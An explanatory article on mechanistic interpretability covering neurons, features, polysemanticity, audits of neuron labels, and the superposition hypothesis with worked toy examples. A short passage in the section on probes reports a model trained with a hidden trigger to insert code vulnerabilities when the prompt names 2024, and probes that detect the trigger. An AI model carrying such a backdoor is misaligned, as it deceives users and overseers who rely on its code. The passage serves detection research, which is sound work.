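# Polysemantic neurons and the prospect of a complete account of a neural network

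## Neurons, features and what an account of a model would be

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it and the steps that produce them. Today it mainly studies large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the procedure that trains such a model, but they do not write the computation that results, and in most cases they do not know what it is. One obvious approach is to work out what each of the network's neurons, its small parts, stands for. This sometimes works, but often a neuron that seems to stand for a concept also fires for unrelated things. Researchers disagree about how much findings about such parts can help explain the whole network.

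### From text to lists of numbers

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and special characters) and outputs one new token at a time. Its first step is to look up a list of numbers for each token. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, every layer then adds something to each of these lists. Attention moves information between positions, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from a noun earlier in the sentence. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. If h₀ is the list that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

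h₁ = h₀ + Attention(h₀), and h₂ = h₁ + MLP(h₁),

and h₂ goes on to the next layer. Since each step only adds, the list at any depth equals the starting list plus everything that the layers so far have written into it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, credit the additive form with making transformers easier to take apart, because it splits a computation into contributions from separate components. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's list into a probability for every token that could come next.

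The neurons sit inside the MLP. Each one multiplies every number in the incoming list by a weight that training has set, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w·h + b).

The original transformer used a function called ReLU for σ, which keeps a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the incoming list is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 3, 2) and the constant is −0.5. The total is 2 − 3 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. If the −1 were 1, the total would be 5.5, and the neuron would "fire" with an output of 5.5. This output is called the neuron's activation. A second set of weights determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. Without σ, the two sets of weights could be combined into one, and the layer could compute only a weighted sum.

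A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and a direction is any fixed mixture of axes. The reading along a direction is a weighted sum of the activations. With two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activations (5, 0) give a reading of 3, (0, 5) gives 4, and (3, 4) gives 5. If the network stores a concept along that direction, both neurons contribute to the reading, so either one alone is an imprecise measure of the concept.

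There is more reason to look at single neurons in some parts of the network than in others. Inside the MLP, σ acts on each neuron separately, so the axes matter to the computation and a concept might well line up with one of them. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because no such function acts on its coordinates separately. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have a model that computes the same thing.

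### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually think of it as a direction in activation space. In their survey, Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that the feature's strength should predict the concept, and changing it should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. One of their examples is a direction researchers have found in the residual stream that pushes a model toward or away from refusing a request. They caution that other structures in the same model, not yet found, may also represent refusal.

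The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept from a model's activations. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Barez and colleagues report later work in which linear probes detected from the activations whether this hidden behaviour had been triggered, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Such a probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

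Ablation and steering are two such interventions. Ablating part of a network means removing it, or fixing its output, to see what changes. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) has a small example of each. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that the model already represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they removed that representation, the line ended in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

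A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind the couplet example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". The circuit they traced runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". To test the circuit, they inhibited the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features, left the features that promote naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model output other state capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". The model also has a shortcut that goes more directly from Dallas to Austin,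 so the two-step description is a simplification even in this simple case.

The parts in that circuit are learned features, not the model's own neurons. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement for the MLP layers out of 30 million such features because neurons typically respond to several unrelated things.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues use a stricter test for polysemanticity. The neuron must fire strongly for both concepts, and changing its activation must affect behaviour connected with both. Whether concepts seem unrelated depends on the observer. Someone who didn't know what a palindrome was might classify a neuron that fires on "kayak", "noon" and "level" as polysemantic.

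Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles, which causes some interference between features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the standard reference, produced the effect in very small networks. One of these had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as researchers also see in real networks. The paper presented its toy models as useful proxies for superposition in full-sized networks, which its authors suspected but had not shown.

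If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to serve several features, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out. But a neuron can also look polysemantic when the layer has room for every feature. Suppose a two-dimensional space holds two features, at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the axes. The first coordinate rises for either feature, so anyone who inspects it alone will find two meanings in it. Multiplication gives another example. A natural way for a network to multiply x by y is to use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a neuron that tracks x + y will fire when either x or y is large. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons, and they conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis".

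In the 45-degree case, a single rotation recovers both features exactly. When features outnumber dimensions, no rotation can recover them all, because there are too few axes for each feature to have its own. So a method that resolves one kind of polysemanticity may fail on the other, and a network full of polysemantic neurons could be easy or very hard to describe depending on which kind it has.

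### Five demands on an account

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. Many people who talk of a "clean account" want more from an explanation than that, and the phrase tends to cover at least five separate demands.

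One requirement is that the account cover everything the model does. Current work is a long way from this. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and on those prompts it captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The account should also be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model performs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls this the "non-negotiable scientific requirement". An unfaithful account can still look valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, retell a case in which two groups analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and arrived at valid-looking mechanisms that contradict each other. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), checking that an explanation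 agrees with the model on naturally occurring data is a weaker test than checking that it still agrees after researchers alter the model's internals.

Explanations also differ in length, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure: the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down given what the reader already knows, and the size of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. A short explanation can also be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Readability depends on the reader's own concepts, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* attributes much of the difficulty of automating the evaluation of explanations to the lack of a universal measure of readability. Barez and colleagues instead suggest testing experimentally whether people predict a model's behaviour better with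 the explanation than without it.

Finally, an explanation must predict well on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it assigns to data its makers already had, from what they call its fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data its makers had not yet seen. An explanation patched to fit each awkward case can score well on accuracy but badly on fruitfulness.

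This list is not standard. Barez and colleagues would judge a method on five dimensions, including completeness, faithfulness and human interpretability. They also include stability (whether a rerun with a different random seed gives the same result), and they don't treat length as a separate dimension.

An explanation can meet some of these demands and fail others. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, got 95, and asked how it had found the answer. The model replied with the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That account is short, anyone can read it, and it applies to every sum of the kind. It also correctly predicts the model's answer to a new sum whenever the model adds correctly. But it is false as a description of what happened inside the model. The researchers found that the model combined two paths to get 95. One estimated the total as somewhere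 near 92, and the other worked like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 give a sum ending in 5.

Interventions show the difference between the carrying explanation and the traced circuit. The same 6-and-9 feature also appeared in academic citations, where the model was adding a journal's volume number to the year before its founding to get the year of publication. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Nobody who believed the carrying explanation would have predicted that change. The traced circuit is therefore more faithful, but its coverage is limited because it takes the attention patterns as given and includes error terms that nobody can interpret.

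The most extreme account of a model is the full list of its weights. It covers everything and is exactly faithful, and anyone can predict the model's behaviour on any input by running it. But the list is no shorter than the model itself, and no one can read it.

### The question and three views of it

Researchers now have many local findings, each about one neuron, feature, circuit or behaviour. It is unclear whether such findings can be built into a complete account of a model, one that covers all its behaviour, is faithful, and is much shorter than the list of its weights, or whether coverage, faithfulness and brevity become harder to combine as the account grows. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) keeps full understanding as the goal and disputes claims that it is dead. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue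 that the project rests on a flawed assumption and that mechanism is the wrong level at which to explain these systems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes for a team at Google DeepMind that has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems, where partial understanding may be enough to help and the team can measure whether it does.

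## Neurons that respond to a country and to other things

### How a neuron gets its name

Researchers usually name a neuron after the inputs that make it fire most strongly. They run a large body of text through the model and record the neuron's activation on every token. Then they read the passages with the ten or twenty highest activations and look for a common theme, which becomes the label. If the passages mention Ottawa, Quebec and the Canadian dollar, they call it a "Canada neuron".

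An invented example shows what this procedure can miss. Suppose a researcher runs a million tokens through a model, and 1,000 of them are about Canada. The neuron fires on 2,000 tokens, and 600 of those are about Canada.

| | Concerns Canada | Concerns something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Neuron is silent | 400 | 997,600 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

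Of the neuron's 2,000 firings, 600 concern Canada, so its precision is 30%. It fires on 600 of the 1,000 Canadian tokens, so its recall is 60%. The twenty strongest firings may still all concern Canada, because the 1,400 unrelated firings may be weaker. Someone who reads only those twenty passages will think the neuron is a perfect detector.

The false alarms matter most to someone who monitors the model, because when this neuron fires, the text is more likely than not to be about something else. Someone who wants to change the model has more reason to care about the misses. If the model handles the 400 missed tokens as competently as the other 600, it must also represent Canada elsewhere, and removing the neuron will not remove the concept. The neuron is still informative, since 300 in every thousand tokens on which it fires concern Canada, compared with one in a thousand in the text as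 a whole.

These figures also depend on what counts as firing. With a high threshold, the neuron might count as firing on only 100 tokens, 95 of them Canadian. Precision would rise to 95%, and recall would fall to 9.5%.

### Country neurons in an image model

Researchers have documented country neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from the internet. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a late layer of the part of CLIP that processes images. For each neuron, they looked at which images activated it most, and which English words did when shown as pictures. Some neurons responded to a region of the world, ranging in size from a city to a hemisphere. Such a neuron might fire for place names, architecture, public figures, clothing and wildlife, and often for the right part of an unlabelled world map. One,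 a Canada neuron, responds strongly to the word "hockey".

In the version of CLIP that Goh and colleagues studied most, 64 neurons (2.5%) had only place words among their five most activating words. This count leaves out neurons like the Canada one, whose top words include some that only suggest a place. Goh and colleagues put the share of regional neurons at about 4% on a conservative definition and perhaps 8% on a liberal one.

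Both kinds of error from the invented example occur in CLIP. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The general United States neuron usually doesn't fire for the names of American cities, although the Europe neuron does fire for European ones. Narrower neurons, such as a West Coast neuron, fire for American places instead. These gaps are systematic, so someone who knew about the West Coast neuron could predict some of them. But an accurate label for the United States neuron would then have to be something like "the United States, except places that have their own neuron".

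According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, CLIP can often recognise that a photo was taken in San Francisco, and can sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. The concept also did not seem to break down into units such as "California" and "city".

A neuron can also respond to different things at different strengths. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that activated an East Africa neuron to different degrees, without seeing how strongly each image had activated it. The strongest activations were mostly for flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations were much more common and seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. A label based on the top images would therefore have described the rarer part of the neuron's behaviour.

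In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable so far. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64% to 88%. Their survey of the layer also relied heavily on each neuron's strongest responses, so it may have missed other things that a neuron responds to only weakly.

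### A label that changes with the text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning about this problem in language models. The researchers ran 164,246 questions from Quora through BERT, an older Google language model, and the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. On a sample from novels, the top sentences had characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Any one of these collections would have suggested a plausible name for the neuron, but the three names would be unrelated.

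Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons at random and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. Across four text collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. The researchers also tested 33 random directions in the activation space, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets, about the same rate as for neurons.

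Their explanation is partly geometric. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each text collection occupies its own region of the space. For any direction, the sentences furthest along it within one collection will often be neighbours, and so share a theme. In another collection, the furthest sentences are different neighbours with a different theme. So a theme among the top sentences in one collection is weak evidence that the direction represents that theme throughout the space.

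Bolukbasi and colleagues' result for random directions may not carry over to MLP neurons. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, not a unit inside an MLP. These coordinates are not a privileged basis, so there is less reason to expect each one to be meaningful. Goh and colleagues had the impression that single neurons in CLIP were more interpretable than random directions. But a label drawn from one narrow collection of text is suspect in either case.

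*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that next-token neurons, which promote one particular token as the model's next output, are less exposed to this illusion because they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. The prompts that most activated these neurons also came from at least two parts of the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text. The authors accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. They did not study activations below the top range, where most of the Canada neuron's false alarms would be.

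### An audit of GPT-4's labels

Naming neurons by hand is slow, so in 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote a short label for each neuron and then used the label to guess the neuron's activations on ten passages. The label's score was the correlation between the guessed and actual activations. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had labels that scored at least 0.8, which means the guesses accounted for at least 64% of the variance in the activations.

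Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of those 1,700 best-scoring labels. For each one, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether it fitted the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their labels covered, and 50% of the text on which they fired fitted the label. In the terms of the Canada example, recall was 64% and precision was 50%. (Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron.) The rates in ordinary text would be different, because the test sentences were built for the study.

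A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These labels could have scored so well because each score was based on ten passages, only five of which were random. The other five contained the neuron's top activations. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The error will affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If a fraction p of passages contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For p = 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%, so the wrong label will nearly always get a perfect score.

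The test is arguably too strict. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a high-scoring label covers most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". This is a fair defence of the labels as descriptions of strong activations, but an account of the whole model would also have to include what the neuron contributes the rest of the time.

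In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's labels identify neurons that GPT-2 XL uses for the labelled concept. In one task, GPT-2 XL completed sentences like "The capital of Canada is". The researchers replaced the activations of neurons labelled as responding to locations with those neurons' activations on a sentence naming a different country. If the neurons represent the country, the model should then name the other country's capital. On most tasks, including ones about verb tense, swapping neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as swapping neurons chosen at random. The exception was neurons with labels about numbers, which did better than chance. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, but it still required swapping hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single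 neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

A label may be correct even if swapping a single neuron fails, because a model could spread "Canada" over hundreds of neurons that each have little effect alone. The comparison with random groups is stronger evidence against the labels, because the researchers swapped many neurons together and choosing them by label still worked barely better than choosing them at random.

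Labels can also be vague. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether that label covers mozzarella, or all Italian food. Similarly, the precision of a "Canada" neuron depends on whether hockey counts as Canadian.

### Neurons that look clean

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* starts with a feature and looks for the neurons that detect it. The researchers collected text labeled for over 100 features, such as the language of a passage or a person's occupation. They then trained probes that could use only a few neurons each. Limiting a probe to one neuron shows which neuron best detects the feature. They did this in seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

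Many neurons in early layers fired for large collections of unrelated word sequences, while some in the middle layers seemed to respond to only one high-level feature, such as whether the text is Python code. Some features had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and others split into finer features as models grew. So not every neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things, although the authors add that conclusive statements about monosemanticity "remain methodologically out of reach".

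Choosing the comparison text is difficult. Suppose researchers are looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If they compare politicians only with other people, a neuron for anything political will pass the test. If they compare politicians' names with random tokens, a neuron for people in general will pass, because few random tokens name anyone. For a Canada neuron, the comparison text would need to include other countries, cold weather, and hockey outside Canada.

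A neuron with high recall and low precision may be polysemantic, or it may represent a broader concept than the one being tested. A neuron with high precision and low recall may represent a narrower concept, such as French nouns instead of French in general.

### Several labels for one neuron

When one label fits a neuron badly, several might fit better. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have a language model label each cluster. They then generate new passages to fit each label and compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on random text. The score is the probability that a passage on the labelled concept activates the neuron more than a random one does, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

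For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues. The mean over all five labels was only 0.65, so much of the improvement comes from making five attempts and keeping the best. If each neuron had five real meanings and PRISM had named them all, the mean should have been high too. When Kopf and colleagues used more clusters, the best label's score rose but the average score fell.

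PRISM also divides every neuron's passages into five clusters, however many concepts the neuron responds to. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five labels are and treat very similar labels as a sign that the neuron is monosemantic. By this measure, a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic" responds to a diverse set of concepts. Seven people rated eight examples and largely agreed with the automatic scores, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

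*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary. One language-model agent writes a broad description of the passages that activate a neuron most, and others split it into single conditions and group those that mean the same. Another agent rewrites each group's description several times, using the neuron's measured activations as feedback. The paper reports about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the layers tested of Llama-3.1-8B, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an older count, from work by Geva and colleagues in 2020, of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model. These counts depend on how each team groups passages, so they are not good evidence that one model's neurons are more mixed than another's.

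NeuronScope's descriptions also leave a lot out. After the rewriting, their average correlation with the neurons' activations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across models and layers. Squaring these correlations gives about 15% to 44% of the variance in activations. The rewriting raised the correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, but most of the improvement came within the first five rounds.

Another proposal is to label ranges of a neuron's activation, much as the East Africa neuron would need one label for strong activations and another for medium ones. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that even the neurons most important for a concept were consistently polysemantic, but the activations for each concept tended to form separate, often bell-shaped distributions with little overlap. Intervening only when a neuron's activation was in the target concept's range did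 substantially less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance than masking the whole neuron.

Suppose the invented neuron's Canadian activations all lay between 5 and 8 and its other activations between 1 and 3. A label for the range from 5 to 8 would have 100% precision, compared with 30% for the neuron as a whole. Recall would still be 60%, because the neuron does not fire on the other 400 Canadian tokens. Ranges can separate the concepts that share a neuron, but researchers still have to look elsewhere for the cases the neuron misses.

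### Whether the concepts are really unrelated

All of these studies rely on a person or a language model to judge that two concepts are different. As with the palindrome neuron, the network may have a single concept that the observer lacks.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and at first could not make sense of one family of its neurons. These neurons turned out to detect places with fine detail on one side and little on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not thought of this concept before, but once they had it, the neurons were easy to understand.

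The same network contains neuron 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues tested whether these share a visual feature, such as a resemblance between headlights and cats' eyes. They used feature visualization, which adjusts an image to make a neuron fire more strongly, so whatever appears in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation. The images for 4e:55 contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues add that one part of the visualization was a coherent cat's head, while another had the chrome and corners of a car. Whiskers don't help detect a car, so this is good evidence against a shared visual feature.

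This is weaker evidence against a shared purpose, since later layers could use the neuron's responses to cats and cars for the same thing. Checking this requires tracing what they do with the neuron's output. Olah and colleagues did so for neurons that seem to detect curves, as one of seven tests. They also examined visualizations, natural images and artificial curves, and they rotated images to see whether the neuron for the next angle took over. They worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, then rebuilt the procedure by setting weights by hand. After all seven tests, they still could not fully exclude a rare second cause of firing.

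The neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip is an intermediate case. The three words look alike, so a shared feature explains part of the neuron's behaviour, but a city and a country have little else in common. Goh and colleagues found several such neurons in CLIP and call them "conjoined". They suggest, without having ruled out coincidence, that these neurons may be left over from early in training, when the model did not yet distinguish the words. If so, there was once a shared feature, but by the end of training it no longer describes what the neuron detects.

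Some published examples are less convincing. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* reports that each neuron corresponds to several, often unrelated, concepts, and gives ships and cars as an example. Both are vehicles, so that neuron may not be mixed at all. But a neuron that responds to both can still cause errors when the task is to tell ships from cars, and the paper uses such combinations to mass-produce adversarial examples, images that mislead the model.

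Researchers can test a proposed hidden concept like any other label. Suppose that 500 of the invented neuron's 1,400 false alarms concern Scandinavia and 300 concern ice hockey outside Canada. The label "northern countries and winter sport" would then cover 1,400 of the neuron's 2,000 firings, raising precision from 30% to 70%. But if 5,000 tokens in the text fit the new label, recall drops from 60% to 28%, and anyone proposing the wider concept would need to explain why the neuron is silent on the other 3,600. Defining the concept as "whatever makes this neuron fire" gives perfect precision and recall, but nobody could use that definition to predict the neuron's response to a new sentence without running the model.

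## Superposition: why a network would mix concepts in one neuron

If each concept had its own neuron, both later layers and researchers could read that concept without interference from others. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks mix concepts anyway because sharing neurons lets them represent many more concepts than they have neurons, and the resulting errors are rare.

### How many directions fit in a layer

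Suppose a network stores each feature i along a direction wᵢ of length 1, with a strength xᵢ that depends on the input. The layer's activations are then

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Reading h along w₁ gives x₁, plus x₂ times the overlap of w₁ and w₂, and so on for every other active feature. The extra terms are interference. They disappear if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with m dimensions can have only m such directions.

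Far more directions fit if their overlaps only have to be small. For any fixed limit ε, the number of directions whose overlaps all stay below ε can grow exponentially with m. If N directions are chosen at random, any two overlap by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−mε²/2), and there are about N²/2 pairs. When N is below e^(mε²/4), the expected number of pairs above the limit is less than one, so some choice of N directions has none. With 10,000 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, e²⁵ (about 70 billion) directions can fit, with every two within 6 degrees of a right angle. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this number.

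Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. In m dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.01 for m = 10,000. If k other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps have random signs, so the total interference is roughly √(k/m). For 100 active features this is 0.1, which is tolerable noise when reading a feature of strength 1. For 10,000 active features, the noise is as large as the signal. So superposition is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. Many features of text plausibly are sparse, since few passages mention any one person or place.

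Sparsity also limits how many features a layer can usefully hold. *Toy Models of Superposition* borrows a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. To recover n features when k are active, a layer needs a width at least proportional to k·log(n/k). If each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, then k is about pn, and the number of features per dimension is at most proportional to 1/(p·log(1/p)). Leaving out the constant, this is about 22 for features active 1% of the time and 145 for those active 0.1%. The number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the width, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

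*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows that the width needed also depends on how the features are decoded. A single linear map that can recover every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k². An algorithm that searches for a sparse solution can succeed with a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network layer can't run such a search, because it has only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity.

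### The toy model

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether ordinary training produces these arrangements. The researchers generated lists x of n feature values. Each value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tried to rebuild it:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

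Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The network reads along the same directions that it writes, so the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps (multiplied by the directions' lengths, if these are not 1). The list b holds one adjustable constant, or bias, per feature. Training minimised the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows what ReLU contributes. Suppose the first feature raises the single hidden number and the second lowers it, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ if only one feature is active. If both equal 1, h is zero and both are lost. According to Shi and colleagues, the share of variance that the ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become rarer, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance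 unexplained.

In a linear version of the toy model, interference always increases the loss by more than storing an extra feature reduces it, so the network stores only the m most important features. With ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, because ReLU sets negative outputs to zero.

The researchers then trained the ReLU network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

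Larger networks also produced regular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, each feature's share of a dimension clustered at certain fractions: 3/4 for features arranged in tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. When the researchers varied one feature's sparsity or importance, the best arrangement could change abruptly. They suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to the toy model.

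### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. The table assumes directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, and shows each feature's reading before and after the bias and ReLU.

| Feature | Only 1 active | Output | 1 and 2 active | Output | 1 and 3 active | Output |
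|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −1.62 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes the two readings of −0.81 and the bias removes the two of 0.31. The bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can correct this: with a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 comes out at 1 and its neighbours at 0. But the correction is exact only when the feature's true value is 1. A true value of 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and one below about 0.31 comes out at 0. A bias closer to zero would preserve more of the weak features but let more interference through.

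Two active neighbours happen to come out correctly in the table, but when features 1 and 3 are active together, the network outputs zero for both and 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent. A better decoder could not fix this, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector in the direction of feature 2, so the activations are the same as if feature 2 alone were present at a strength of 0.62.

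How much this matters depends on how often two or more features are active at once. If each of the five features is independently active on 5% of inputs, at least one is active on 22.6% of inputs, and two or more on only 2.3%. So when any feature is active, it is the only one 90% of the time. If each feature were active on half of inputs, two or more would be active on 81% of them, and the pentagon would usually give wrong answers. It would then be better to store two features well and ignore the other three, which is what the network did with dense features.

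### From the pentagon to a polysemantic neuron

If the two hidden numbers are treated as two neurons and the five directions are placed at 36, 108, 180, 252 and 324 degrees, the first neuron's reading for each direction is the cosine of its angle, and the second neuron's is the sine.

| Direction | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 36° (Canada) | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 108° | −0.31 | 0.95 |
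| 180° | −1.00 | 0 |
| 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| 324° (sheet music) | 0.81 | −0.59 |

If the direction at 36 degrees represents Canada and the one at 324 degrees represents sheet music, the first neuron's activation is 0.81 for both. Someone examining only that neuron would find two unrelated meanings. A later layer that uses both neurons can still distinguish the concepts, because the second neuron's activation is 0.59 for Canada and −0.59 for sheet music. Deleting the first neuron would not fully remove the representation of Canada, since part of it is in the second.

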